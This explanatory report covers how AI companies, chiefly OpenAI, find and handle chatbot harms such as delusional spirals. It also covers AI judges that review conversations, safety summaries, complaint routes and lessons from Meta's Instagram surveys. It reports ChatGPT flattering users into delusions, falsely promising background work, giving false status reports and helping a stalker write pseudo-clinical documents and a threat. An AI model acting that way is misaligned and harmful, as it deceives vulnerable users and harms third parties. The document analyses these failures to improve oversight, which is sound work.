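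Moore and colleagues cite Anthropic's published estimate that 2.9 percent of conversations with Claude are "affective", meaning that people seek things like emotional support, advice or companionship. The estimate is a share of conversations, not users, and affective use may be harmless or helpful, so it can't show whether Claude has more or fewer troubled users than ChatGPT.

Averages across all users can also hide the people at greatest risk. A study by MIT Media Lab and OpenAI found that, among heavy users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, emotional exchanges made up a large share of use for only a small group. This group was also more likely to regard ChatGPT as a friend. The researchers caution that effects on so few people may not be noticeable in overall trends. A company could therefore cut the average rate of sycophancy without helping its most attached users, and it would need to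 track that group separately to find out.

### Models that judge conversations

An AI judge is a language model that reads a conversation and explains what the chatbot did wrong. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses such judges to find faults that its staff did not know to look for.

1. OpenAI takes past ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allow it to use their data to improve its models.
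2. The judge looks for conversations in which the user's sentiment deteriorates, for example because the user grows frustrated or discouraged.
3. It then considers whether ChatGPT did something that could have caused the change. It quotes the evidence and describes the apparent effect on the user.
4. Models group the judge's findings into themes, which show researchers where a chatbot goes wrong repeatedly.

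Conversations with falling sentiment were roughly twice as likely as others to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. In one, ChatGPT repeatedly promised to work in the background and deliver a result later, which it could not do. The user waited hours before ChatGPT admitted this. The judge inferred that the promises were false from contradictions between ChatGPT's messages. A similar analysis might have exposed the false status reports Brooks received.

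Judges can also find problems that no single message contains. In another conversation, ChatGPT ended eight consecutive replies by asking for permission to continue instead of taking the obvious next step. Each question was harmless, but after so many the user was annoyed enough to ask it to stop. Delusional spirals also build up over many messages, although none of Sheahan's seven examples involves a delusion.

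OpenAI tested its judges on a mixture of real conversations and ones in which people had deliberately tried to provoke bad behaviour. The judges scored severity from 0 (no misalignment) to 7 (most severe). GPT-5 matched human experts' scores more closely than two older models, o3 and o1, did. It also had a higher F1 score, which rises when a judge finds more real problems and raises fewer false alarms. But the test set contained a larger share of bad behaviour than normal traffic does, so false alarms would make up more of what the same judge flagged in everyday use.

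In a further check, the judges compared several generations of ChatGPT and found differences that users had already noticed, such as GPT-5's cooler tone. This suggests the judges respond to real features of a model, but it is weaker evidence that they can find a harm nobody has noticed yet.

Conversations where the user's sentiment falls are a useful place to start, but most violations probably occur elsewhere. If, for illustration, sentiment fell in 5 percent of conversations, and these were twice as likely as the rest to contain a violation, they would make up only about 10 percent of all conversations with violations. In the other 90 percent, the user would seem no worse at the end than at the start.

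### Delusional users who are happy

A search that starts from falling sentiment could miss a delusional spiral, because the user may enjoy it. *Who's in Charge?* found that users who adopted false beliefs gave Claude above-average ratings. All 19 users in the logs that Moore and colleagues examined expressed affection for the chatbot, and one thanked it for being "the best mental lab partner a monkey could ask for".

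Micky Small's case is less clear-cut. She told OPB that when ChatGPT first said it had been with her through lifetimes, she thought the idea was "absolutely insane". It went on to tell her that she was 42,000 years old, and she began to find its messages compelling. If she typed her early doubts, a judge might have noticed the change in tone and found that ChatGPT was inventing a story and presenting it as fact. Once she was convinced, her mood would have given the judge less evidence until her soulmate failed to appear at the beach, and by then she had already been harmed.

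Some spirals are unpleasant. Brooks became frightened and repeatedly asked for reality checks, and many of the 19 users went through crises while talking to the chatbot. Monitoring for falling sentiment should therefore detect some spirals, but probably late or during brief moments of doubt, and it could miss users for as long as they stay happy.

OpenAI could test this by running its judges on the logs of people who later reported a spiral, if they consent, and comparing the date of the first flag with the date each user came to believe the delusion. Sheahan reports no such test. In the meantime, OpenAI could run its judges on a random sample of long, cheerful conversations and those in which ChatGPT claims to be sentient or says the user is very important. Almost all of Brooks's transcript would have met the last criterion.

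### Summaries

Researchers can often learn that a problem is common without reading anyone's conversation. A company can have a model summarize each conversation without names or other identifying details, group the similar summaries, and show researchers only a description of each group. If one group consisted of users who believed they had found a flaw in encryption, researchers could see that the same delusion was appearing in many accounts. They could then test the model on that subject without knowing who the users were.

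This privacy protection can make harm harder to find and address. A careful company would hide small groups because they can identify people, but a new kind of harm may affect only a few users at first, so staff could miss it. Staff who see only the groups also can't help anyone in them. And if the summariser describes a delusional conversation as "physics research", the conversation is put in a harmless category before a person has seen it.

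OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced another use for summaries. "Safety summaries" are short notes about earlier signs of serious danger that ChatGPT can take into account in later conversations. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time. Suppose a user says on Monday that they want to die, then asks an ambiguous question about medication on Thursday. ChatGPT can use Monday's note to answer Thursday's question more cautiously.

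In OpenAI's internal tests across several conversations, the change increased safe responses by 39 percent in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52 percent in cases involving harm to others. OpenAI did not publish the starting rates. If 40 percent of responses had been safe before, a relative improvement of 39 percent would bring the figure to about 56 percent, leaving about 44 percent unsafe. The summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. An error in a summary could affect how ChatGPT treats someone in a later conversation, and the user may not know why.

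These safety summaries cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI said in May 2026 that it might extend the method to biology and cybersecurity, but it did not mention delusions or dependence. A spiral into delusion or dependence that involves no talk of violence or self-harm would therefore produce no summary, even over dozens of conversations.

### Safety review and training review

People read ChatGPT conversations for either safety or training, and their purpose affects what they can do about harm. Safety reviewers look for users who are dangerous or in danger. Training reviewers rate replies so that OpenAI can improve the model.

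OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the company's safety process, focusing mainly on violence. Automated systems, including classifiers and reasoning models, flag an account or conversation. A trained reviewer then examines the flagged material, the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern of behaviour. The reviewer can dismiss the case, find a violation or escalate it for closer investigation. OpenAI can ban the user, who can appeal, or refer the case to the police, as under its 2025 rules.

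Parents who have linked their account to their teenager's may also receive an alert if the system and human reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress. The alert doesn't include the conversation. In April 2026, OpenAI was also planning to let adults nominate a trusted contact who could receive a notification. A relative might then learn of a crisis without seeing the chat, but only if the process works. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered a report that the parent alerts had not worked for some families.

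The capacity for this work seems limited. Pulitzer Center describes a small team that has millions of messages to go through and, according to the story's headline, reads the darkest chats "too late to help". A team with that workload has to concentrate on the most urgent cases, which are unlikely to include a happy user who believes they have a new theory of physics.

Training review involves many more people. According to Cox, OpenAI is hiring hundreds of contractors to rate and critique ChatGPT's replies, and they sometimes see whole conversations. Internal documents show that the contractors are training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and to stop presenting itself as human-like. Both changes could reduce delusional spirals. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models.

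The contractors don't see usernames, which protects privacy but prevents them from contacting a user who seems to be in danger. They can help make ChatGPT less sycophantic for everyone, but a contractor who comes across someone like Brooks needs a way to pass the conversation to staff who can identify and help him. Safety reviewers can act on an individual account, but they work under policies that are mostly about what users do. They need a similar way to report faults in the chatbot to the safety team, and OpenAI's description of its review process doesn't include one.

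### Privacy, opt-outs and false alarms

A person who works with the prompts told Cox that users would not imagine "some contractor somewhere" analysing what they write. OpenAI tries to remove personal information before the contractors see a conversation, but acknowledges that sensitive details can get through. In September 2026, two users filed a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI had misled them about privacy and let outside companies review millions of conversations without consent (Law360, *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*).

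Safety review has drawn similar objections. In August 2025, OpenAI disclosed that it could refer threats to the police. Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Scanning Users' ChatGPT Conversations and Reporting Content To Police* quotes Futurism's complaint that the company buried this in the middle of a long post. People who fear that a stranger or the police will read their messages may stop confiding in the chatbot. Some would turn to a friend or doctor instead, but others might tell nobody.

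Opt-outs give users some control but leave gaps in the evidence. OpenAI's AI judges examine only conversations from users who allow their data to be used to improve its models. People who discuss a secret discovery or a love affair with a chatbot may be more likely than others to turn that setting off, so the judges' results could understate these harms. OpenAI's account of its safety review does not mention such an opt-out. A company could let users refuse training but still agree to an automated check for signs of crisis.

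False alarms would be the largest practical problem if a company tried to check on every user who might be delusional. Suppose 560,000 of 800 million weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania, and a classifier finds 90 percent of them but also flags 1 percent of everyone else. It would flag 504,000 people correctly and about 8 million wrongly. Spending 10 minutes reviewing each flagged user would take more than 35,000 full-time staff.

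Having an AI judge check the flagged conversations would help a great deal. If it performed as well as the first system, it would pass on about 454,000 real cases and 80,000 false ones. This is the best case, since both systems might make the same mistakes, such as confusing a fantasy novel with a sincere belief. Reviewing the remaining cases would still take about 2,200 people, so the company would have to rank the cases by urgency, have people review the most urgent, and let the chatbot respond to the rest by itself.

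The company also has to consider how contacting users might affect them. Three of the 19 users in the logs felt that they were being watched, and a message about their flagged conversations would prove them partly right. Moore and colleagues suggest exploring a gentler option, in which crisis responders review flagged chats and join them directly. That might feel less like surveillance if the chatbot first asked whether the user wanted to talk to a person. In less urgent cases, changing how the chatbot replies may be enough, since a more sceptical answer does little harm if the user was only writing fiction.

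### What only the user can report

A chat log records what the chatbot and the user wrote, but much of the harm happens elsewhere. It wouldn't show that Small had waited on a beach for someone who didn't exist unless she came back and told ChatGPT. It also might not show that a user had lost a job, stopped sleeping or recovered. A conversation may end suddenly because the user came to their senses, went into hospital or moved to another company's chatbot.

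Moore and colleagues had unusually complete logs but lacked official diagnoses and information on mental health outcomes. They could be more confident about some events because journalists had independently investigated them or the users had described them in interviews, sources that an AI company does not have if it relies only on its own searches.

Users' own descriptions of their experience can also correct the search. A judge might classify months of romantic messages as dependence, while the user considers them a game and has a full life offline. Another user might write cheerfully every day and later explain that the conversations ended their marriage. The company can't reliably tell from the text alone which user was harmed, so it needs to ask some of the people whose conversations it flags and some of those whose conversations it doesn't.

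Complaints are valuable for the same reason. When a user reports a spiral and agrees to share the log, the company can check whether and when its classifiers and judges flagged the conversation. If they missed it, engineers can find out why and search for similar conversations from users who have not complained. Brooks's email gave OpenAI this opportunity.

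## How complaints have reached the people who change the model

User feedback has changed ChatGPT several times. In the best-documented cases, it came through emails to OpenAI's executives and through public posts, rather than through a form or the support desk. A company may receive a report that no one on its safety team reads, and the team may read a report without the model changing, so each step needs its own evidence. For example, OpenAI received Allan Brooks's complaint in 2025, but nothing in its replies shows that anyone who worked on the model read it.

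Most of what outsiders know about how OpenAI has handled complaints internally comes from a New York Times investigation that Khaleej Times republished in November 2025. Some of the current and former employees interviewed spoke with the company's approval, while others spoke anonymously because they feared for their jobs. The account is detailed, but it depends on their memories and on who was willing to talk.

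| Date | Event | How far the feedback got |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | OpenAI researchers study distressed users of Replika, a companion app | Read |
| 2021 | OpenAI bars developers from making adult content | Changed a policy |
| March 2025 | Enthralled users email Sam Altman, who forwards the messages to deputies | Received and passed on |
| April 2025 | Users mock ChatGPT's flattery in public, and OpenAI withdraws the update | Changed the model within days |
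| June 2025 | The head of safety systems presents his team's work on vulnerable users | Safety team at work |
| August 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5, which validates users less | Changed the model |
| August 2025 | Users protest at losing GPT-4o, and OpenAI brings it back | Changed the choice of models |
| October 2025 | OpenAI updates ChatGPT to recognise distress better | Changed the model |
| November 2025 | A stalking victim reports a delusional user | Received, by her account |
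| By spring 2026 | OpenAI removes GPT-4o from ChatGPT | Withdrew the model |

### Replika and the early warnings

OpenAI's staff were discussing emotional dependence on chatbots two years before ChatGPT existed. In 2020, Replika let people create AI friends that ran on OpenAI's language model, and many users fell in love with them. The app grew rapidly during the pandemic, so OpenAI's safety and policy researchers studied it more closely. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote on social media that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal thoughts. They were complaining about Replika, and OpenAI learned of their distress because its researchers were studying the app.

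Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, tested how OpenAI's model handled questions about eating disorders and suicide. It sometimes replied with disturbing, detailed guidance. Some employees then argued in memos and on Slack that Replika was too risky a customer, while others argued that adults should be free to do what they wanted. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI prohibited developers from using its tools for "adult content".

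Researchers had therefore understood the problem, but the new rule covered only part of it, because users had described depending on a companion, which can happen without sexual content. Krueger later said that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

The subject came up again in 2023, after Microsoft built OpenAI's technology into its search engine, Bing. In long conversations the chatbot made threats, and it told a New York Times columnist that it loved him. OpenAI's staff discussed how such a model might manipulate people.

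### The emails of March 2025

In March 2025, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received an influx of puzzling emails. The senders wrote that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Altman forwarded the messages to a few lieutenants and asked them to investigate. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said this put the behaviour "on our radar".

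These emails were hardly complaints. The senders described incredible conversations, so they probably would not have used a form headed "Report a problem", and a support agent might have filed their messages as praise. Altman could see that something was odd and had the authority to assign people to it, so the emails skipped triage. But this route only works if an executive happens to open the message and takes it seriously. It can't serve hundreds of millions of users, and it gives the sender no case number, help or follow-up.

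Getting the leaders' attention had little immediate effect. A few weeks later, OpenAI released the April update that it soon had to withdraw for sycophancy. On May 2, OpenAI acknowledged that such behaviour could raise concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. Brooks began his conversation about pi four days later.

In June, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave an internal talk about making ChatGPT safe for vulnerable users. Afterwards, colleagues approached him on Slack and at lunch, and some described what relatives or friends had been through. Those cases reached the safety team through an employee who knew the person affected. This is probably one of the best routes, because the employee can explain the case and ask about it later, but few users know someone at OpenAI.

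GPT-5 followed in August, about five months after the emails. It validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. OpenAI said an October update made it better at identifying distress and calming conversations down. According to the Times investigation, OpenAI's awareness grew because of a study of heavy users, the failed April update, and reports of troubling conversations, both online and by email. The emails evidently helped, but nobody outside the company can tell whether GPT-5 would have been different without them.

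The child-safety group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found that the new model detected mental health problems better than GPT-4o and gave more specific advice than a suggestion to call a hotline. But it could not detect harmful patterns that developed over many messages. OpenAI said it had since made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations.

Some users were in crisis during those five months. Adam Raine, a California teenager who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT, died in April, and Brooks's spiral lasted for most of May. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died, though not necessarily during those months.

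### Why OpenAI did not see the scale

OpenAI learned from the emails that a problem existed, but not how many people it affected. To find out, the company needed to search users' conversations for distress, but its investigations team was still looking for problems such as fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, the last of which the law required the company to address.

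This remit suited a team that dealt with people who misused ChatGPT, since an investigator can close a fraudster's account and consider the case finished. But someone had to decide that the chatbot's own behaviour was worth investigating, and the investigators' existing targets gave them no reason to.

According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages in Raine's conversations as self-harm content. Raine mentioned suicide 213 times, and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. OpenAI could find such an account without anyone filing a report, but it needed a rule that sent repeated flags to a person who could act on them.

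In early 2023, OpenAI hired an audience measurement firm to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, who later became head of ChatGPT, recalled that researchers found this controversial and asked why it mattered whether people used the product. By April 2025, the rate at which users returned had become an important measure of success. That rate does not distinguish a user who spends ten hours a day in a spiral from one who finds ChatGPT extremely useful.

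A small number of emails can also represent a very large number of people. Suppose 560,000 users showed signs of psychosis or mania, as OpenAI later estimated, and one in 10,000 of them wrote to an executive. The executives would receive 56 emails, enough to puzzle them but too few to suggest half a million cases.

OpenAI made that estimate only after releasing GPT-5, when Heidecke's team analysed a sample of conversations. The number may therefore have been higher in March. Without an earlier count made in the same way, the company can't show how far the new model reduced the problem. A company that receives a cluster of strange reports should sample conversations at once, to learn the scale of the problem and to have a baseline for testing any fix.

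By November 2025, OpenAI was searching for discussions of suicide and self-harm. Its October overview, *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025), also describes sending sensitive parts of conversations to models better suited to handle them. The overview covers training, tests before release and monitoring afterwards, but doesn't mention users' complaints as a source of information.

### The break reminder

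Research can stall inside a company, as complaints can. In autumn 2024, OpenAI's safety researchers worked with a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on the company's first study of users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT. They analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. The human-like voice mode made no difference, though the researchers had expected it to. The people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average.

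The researchers published these findings in March 2025, the same month as the puzzling emails. According to the original version of the Khaleej Times article, one idea from the study was to encourage people in very long sessions to take a break. The safety researchers weren't sure how hard to press the product team for it. Three employees said some people at the company considered the study too small and not rigorously designed. OpenAI dropped the suggestion and revived it months later, after learning how severely some users had been affected.

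The critics were right that a link with heavy use doesn't prove that shorter sessions would help. But waiting for stronger evidence made little sense, because OpenAI could have run a trial to get it. A break reminder is easy to add and remove, and OpenAI routinely tests changes on a portion of its users. It could have tried the reminder on some of them and checked how they were doing a month later.

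The proposal also had a commercial disadvantage, because a successful reminder reduces the time people spend with the product. The employees don't say in their accounts that anyone rejected it for this reason, but the researchers needed the product team to adopt a feature that could worsen one of its main measures. A safety team in that position should be able to take the disagreement to someone who isn't responsible for usage.

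The study of 981 people found that heavy users tended to do worse. Later reports added individual cases, which the study lacked, and showed that the worst outcomes could include hospitalization or death. Neither the study nor the reports could establish how common severe harm was, but together they made the reminder harder to dismiss.

By November 2025, ChatGPT was encouraging users to take breaks during long sessions. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that when eight US states sued OpenAI in October 2026 over harm to users, the company listed break reminders among its existing protections. A reminder may help someone who has lost track of time, but it seems less likely to stop a user who believes the world depends on the next message. The same MIT laboratory found that GPT-5 had improved greatly in simulated mental health crises but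 still faltered when users said they felt addicted to a chatbot.

### Complaints that the safer model was cold

OpenAI received many complaints of the opposite kind when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025. Users protested on Reddit and X that they missed the old model's "warmth", according to Barchart. One Reddit post quoted in TechRadar's *Sam Altman is ‘uneasy’ about the way people use ChatGPT* was titled "4o saved my life. And now it's being shut down". Its writer said the model had filled a void.

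Altman admitted that OpenAI had "totally screwed up some things on the rollout", and the company quickly made GPT-4o available again to paying users. That same month he wrote that OpenAI did not want its AI to reinforce delusions in people in a fragile state. He believed most users could tell reality from fiction or role play, but a small percentage could not. OpenAI had restored a model that it knew carried this risk, though Altman could reasonably argue that most people who wanted it back were not delusional.

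Within days, the protest changed which models users could choose, whereas about five months passed between the March emails and the release of GPT-5. Much of the difference is technical, because a company can bring back an existing model much faster than it can build a new one. But the protesters also had advantages that people recovering from a delusion seldom have. There were many of them, they complained publicly at the same time, and they could name the exact change they wanted.

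Usage targets gave their complaint more weight. In October 2025, Turley warned employees that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, declared a "Code Orange" and cited "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". OpenAI wanted more daily users, and a person who leaves because the chatbot seems cold immediately lowers that number, while one who stays because it affirms a delusion raises it.

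In mid-October, Altman said that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could now make ChatGPT friendlier. Users could now choose from personalities including "candid", "quirky" and "friendly". OpenAI also planned to allow erotic conversations for adults, reversing the position it had taken after Replika. It announced this plan before hearing from a new council of outside experts, which it said it would ask about the possible effects on users' well-being.

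Staff should take the protests seriously. Someone who loses a companion overnight may suffer real distress, and a message about that loss can itself be a report of psychological harm. The sender may need help even if the company has good reason not to restore the model. Staff should also ask what the user misses. The company may be able to restore a chatbot's warm tone while still having it decline to confirm, for example, that a user has discovered a new physics.

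Narrow changes may also avoid the conflict. In 2026 OpenAI introduced safety summaries, which carry notes about earlier signs of danger into later chats, and checked whether they made ordinary conversations worse. Replies in everyday chats were broadly comparable with and without the summaries, and users had no meaningful preference between them. Most users would never notice such a change because it mainly affects conversations where there has been a sign of danger. They are more likely to notice a reduction in sycophancy throughout the model, since many people enjoy the flattery.

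OpenAI eventually removed GPT-4o, officially because its traffic was falling. The Decoder cites a Wall Street Journal report that executives had privately admitted they did not have the model's harmful effects under control. Both reasons may be true. If harm was the deciding reason, OpenAI acted on it roughly a year after the first emails, by abandoning the model. The reports of harm may have mattered little if the decision came down to traffic.

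### Reports that stopped at support

Lawsuits from 2026 describe reports that reached OpenAI and apparently went no further. The most detailed is *Complaint* (2026), which the law firm Edelson PC filed in April for a woman using the name Jane Doe. The complaint alleges that her former boyfriend, a 53-year-old entrepreneur, believed he had invented a cure for sleep apnoea. ChatGPT allegedly encouraged him and helped him write pseudo-clinical reports about her, which he sent to her family and colleagues. Doe does not have his chat logs, and she knows about his dealings with OpenAI mainly because he copied her on the emails.

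According to the complaint, OpenAI's systems flagged the man's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" in August 2025. The company closed the account, rejected his appeal the same day, then restored access a day later and apologised. He wrote to the trust and safety team to demand compensation and included a link to one of the reports about Doe. The team told him to check that he was logged into the correct account. He replied that it was "a matter of life or death" and that he was writing 215 scientific papers, so fast that he had no time to read them.

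Doe's lawyers argue that the employee who restored the account missed obvious warnings, including a conversation titled "Violence list expansion". But the screenshot showing this title dates from around September 25, nearly four weeks after the decision, so it doesn't establish what the employee could have seen. The emails are stronger evidence because OpenAI had received them, regardless of what the chat log contained.

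On November 13, the man emailed OpenAI again to say he had uncovered a century of false medical literature. "You should be aware of this at the highest levels", he wrote. His message resembled the ones Altman had forwarded in March, but he had sent this one to OpenAI's support address and its trust and safety address. Doe forwarded it to both that day with her own account of the stalking. She asked OpenAI to ban him permanently and said that ChatGPT's authoritative-sounding documents were validating his delusions.

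Support replied the next day in a message signed with only a first name. It called her report "extremely serious and troubling" and said that OpenAI was carefully reviewing it. Doe says that she heard nothing more, which doesn't prove that OpenAI did nothing. However, the complaint alleges that the man was still using ChatGPT on December 31, when he had it encode a threatening message for her and her family. Police arrested him in January.

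Doe's report called for two responses. The trust and safety team could have banned the man for harassment, which OpenAI's policies prohibited. But a ban would not have stopped ChatGPT from writing the same kind of document for someone else. The safety team therefore needed an example document and a request to test how readily the model scores a real person's character after hearing only one side of a quarrel. If the report was treated as a single case with one owner and one outcome, staff could easily have overlooked the problem with the model, even if they had handled the harassment perfectly.

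Another plaintiff, Paul Hebert, alleges that OpenAI did not respond to four notifications about suicide in 2025, according to Tech Observer's *OpenAI Faces Product Liability Lawsuit Over Alleged ChatGPT Harm*. Such claims describe what the sender received, but a court would need OpenAI's internal records to learn who read a message. Some of those records may yet emerge, because several states subpoenaed the company in June 2026, as Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026) reports. Florida sued OpenAI that month, but the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) pleads everything beyond OpenAI's public statements on "information and belief", so its claims about the company's internal conduct still need proof.

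### Routes that need no complaint

Users also complain to the chatbot itself, as Brooks did when he typed that someone needed to tell OpenAI immediately. Messages like his used to reach no one at the company. OpenAI now uses AI judges to review past conversations, and they can find problems that users either describe explicitly or only hint at. A complaint typed into ChatGPT could therefore reach researchers, if the user's settings allow it. But the researchers would see it as an example of a fault, and the user would still need a separate reply.

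Complaints can also reach researchers through conversations that people share with Claude's feedback buttons. Anthropic reuses these conversations to test for sycophancy, and its researchers can repeat the tests on each later model. OpenAI could do the same with the logs that people like Brooks offer to its support desk.

Ratings can enter training automatically, but an employee has to read a written account of psychological harm, recognise a fault in the model and turn the account into a test or a training example.

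## How social media platforms handle reports of distressing experiences

Social media companies have dealt with user reports for longer than AI companies, and EU law now regulates how they do it. They usually check a reported post against their rules, which offers little to people distressed by something the rules allow. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, tried to change this at Facebook and later at Instagram. AI companies could copy much of his work, but they can't rely on removing the offending post, which is the platforms' usual remedy.

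### From category menu to appeal

A report on a platform like Instagram typically goes through six stages.

1. **Menu:** the user picks a category, such as spam, bullying or nudity.
2. **Automated screening:** software scores the post or compares it with known illegal material, then acts on it or passes it to a person.
3. **Human review:** a moderator checks the post against the company's rules and sometimes the law.
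4. **Decision:** the company leaves the post up, removes it, shows it to fewer people or penalises its author.
5. **Notice:** the company tells the reporter the outcome and, if it acted, tells the author too.
6. **Appeal:** either of them can ask the company to reconsider.

OpenAI uses much the same procedure for images of child sexual abuse. According to its 2024 report under EU law, classifiers flag a suspicious upload, and the company temporarily removes it until a human moderator reviews it. If the image is illegal, OpenAI removes it permanently and reports it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the US. If not, staff check it against the company's usage policies. The procedure works for such images because a moderator can judge them without knowing anything about the person who reported them, and removal protects everyone who might have seen them.

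Micky Small's report would fail in this process even if everyone did their job, because it doesn't describe a breach of the rules. If she appealed, a second moderator would check the same conversation against the same rules.

### Béjar's redesign and the Instagram survey

From 2009 to 2015, Béjar led Facebook's efforts to keep users safe and supported. Béjar (2023) writes in *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents* that the company worked closely with Marc Brackett and Robin Stern of the Yale Center for Emotional Intelligence to help teenagers with problems on social media. Facebook redesigned its reporting form to let people say how a post made them feel, such as embarrassed, and get help writing to the person who posted it. This gave users an option when a post broke no rules, since a friend may well take down an unflattering photo if asked. Meta later removed some of the safety features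 that Béjar's team had built, according to After Babel's *How To Reduce the Sexual Solicitation of Teens on Instagram*.

Béjar returned in 2019 as a consultant to Instagram. His 14-year-old daughter had been getting sexual propositions there from strangers and had no way to report them. He suggested fairly simple fixes, which the company did not make, and then turned to measuring how many people had such experiences. In November 2020, his team proposed that Instagram set formal goals for reducing "bad experiences", as defined by users, and check whether its support tools helped. Instagram did not adopt the whole proposal, but it provided resources for a large survey.

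The survey, called the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF), ran in June and July 2021. Counts of its respondents vary from nearly 238,000 in Particle's *Meta Presses Key Witness Over Teen Harm Research* to 270,000 in Tansa's *Uploaded and Re-Uploaded*. Internal slides from Meta (2024), which became public in a court case, explain the method. Instagram asked a random sample of users about 22 problems, such as being insulted or threatened, or feeling worse about themselves because of other people's posts. Each person answered questions on five of the problems. If they had experienced any of the five in the past seven days, the software picked one and asked which emotions they had felt, for how long, what they had done about it and whether they had felt supported by Instagram.

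In the past week, 51.6 percent of respondents had experienced at least one problem. The rate was highest among 16- and 17-year-olds, at 57.3 percent, and lowest among people aged 45 or over, at 31.2 percent. The survey covered 22 problems, including too many ads and app crashes, so the 51.6 percent is not a rate of psychological harm. It also understates how many people had at least one of the 22 problems, because each respondent answered questions about five at most.

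On October 5, 2021, Béjar emailed Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, about the gap between what users experienced and what the company acted on. The last column of the table applies his percentages to a million users.

| Stage | Share | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Had a bad experience in the past week | 51% of users | 510,000 |
| Reported it | 1% of those | 5,100 |
| Got the content taken down | 2% of those who reported | 102 |

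Only about one in 5,000 people with a bad experience got the content taken down. Part of this gap is harmless, since few people would file a report about seeing too many ads. Béjar's email did not explain the source of the 1 and 2 percent figures. Even so, a company could learn very little from report counts about how many of its users were unhappy, and almost nothing from removal counts. According to the survey slides, people most often reacted by blocking or muting an account, followed by closing Instagram, but neither action explains to the company what went wrong.

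Béjar wanted a reporting process that first found out what the person had experienced and then offered a suitable remedy. He did not think more moderators or stricter rules would close the gap. Two weeks earlier, a stranger had replied "Get back to the kitchen" to his daughter's post about cars. The comment upset her deeply, but Béjar accepted that it was far from breaking a rule. He asked Zuckerberg what would follow if the rules covered only "a single digit percentage of what is harming people". Facebook's research, using data from 2018, had already found that users rated borderline posts as harmful as posts that broke the rules.

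The email gave 24.4 percent as the share of 13- to 15-year-olds who had received unwanted sexual advances in the past week. Béjar later explained that this was a share of only those who had had some bad experience. About 54 percent of the age group had had one, so the overall rate was roughly 13 percent. Whistleblower Network News gives the same figure in its account of his Senate testimony.

The survey also tested whether Instagram's safety work was succeeding, by comparing ordinary users with a "holdout" group that had not received recent changes by Instagram's well-being teams. Users with the changes were less likely to say they had seen disturbing violent images and had less trouble posting, but they worried more about their data. The slides mention no other statistically significant differences. A count of complaints could not have shown whether the changes were working, because complaints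 can also fall when people give up on reporting.

### Meta's reply and the trials

Meta disputes how much such surveys can show. In a March 2025 deposition, the head of Instagram, Adam Mosseri, called self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic" and said that the company doesn't generally share the results, according to Claims Journal (2026). His criticism has some merit, since people misremember when something happened and interpret words like "threaten" differently, and about a third of BEEF's respondents dropped out before the final question. But Meta had relied on self-reports itself. It ran another regular survey, TRIPS, partly because its product teams wanted to check that users noticed an improvement when the company's own measures of rule-breaking content fell. Distress is also hard to measure without asking people how they feel.

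Meta may have become more reluctant to ask users about distressing experiences. The campaign group Tech Oversight Project (2026) quotes a Meta researcher who wrote that they had been told to delete survey data for "policy/legal reasons" and added, "We're not allowed to ask about emotions in surveys anymore." Mosseri testified that the researcher was mistaken and that Meta still had BEEF data. The group points out that Meta could have kept some of the data and deleted the rest. AI companies that already face lawsuits may also hesitate to collect evidence of harm that a court could later demand.

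In March 2026, a New Mexico jury found Meta liable for misleading consumers about risks to children and ordered it to pay $375 million, and Meta said it would appeal, according to TheWrap's *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case* (2026). Meta's lawyers challenged the BEEF survey's credibility at that trial. The day after the New Mexico verdict, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become hooked on their services as a child, ABA Journal (2026) reported. Both verdicts concern what the companies disclosed and how they ran their products, so they don't confirm the survey's percentages.

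In August, Béjar testified in Oakland, California, in four states' federal trial against Meta. He told jurors that young people suffered harm at high rates without "the attention, investigation, support or remediation that they needed" (Mekelburg and Poritz, 2026, *Ex-Meta Staffer Testifies Daughter, 14, Was Prey on Instagram*). Meta denied wrongdoing and said it had kept improving its tools for protecting children. Béjar also accused the company of focusing on how often and how long people used its products, even when this harmed their mental well-being (Ortutay, 2026, *Former Meta engineer says Instagram took a 'don't ask, don't tell' approach*). OpenAI's safety researchers had a similar conflict when they proposed break reminders. Later in August, Meta agreed to limit teenagers' use of Facebook and Instagram in some US states (The Local, 2026).

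### What EU and UK law require

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) turns most of the standard reporting path into legal duties.

- **Notices:** a service that stores users' content must give people an easy way to report illegal content, confirm that it received the report and tell them its decision.
- **Reasons:** if the service removes content or restricts an account, it must tell the affected user why. The explanation must cover the facts, the law or rule involved, any use of automation and how to challenge the decision.
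- **Appeals:** an online platform must let both reporters and affected users challenge a decision free of charge for at least six months, and software alone may not decide the appeal. Users can also go to an outside dispute body.
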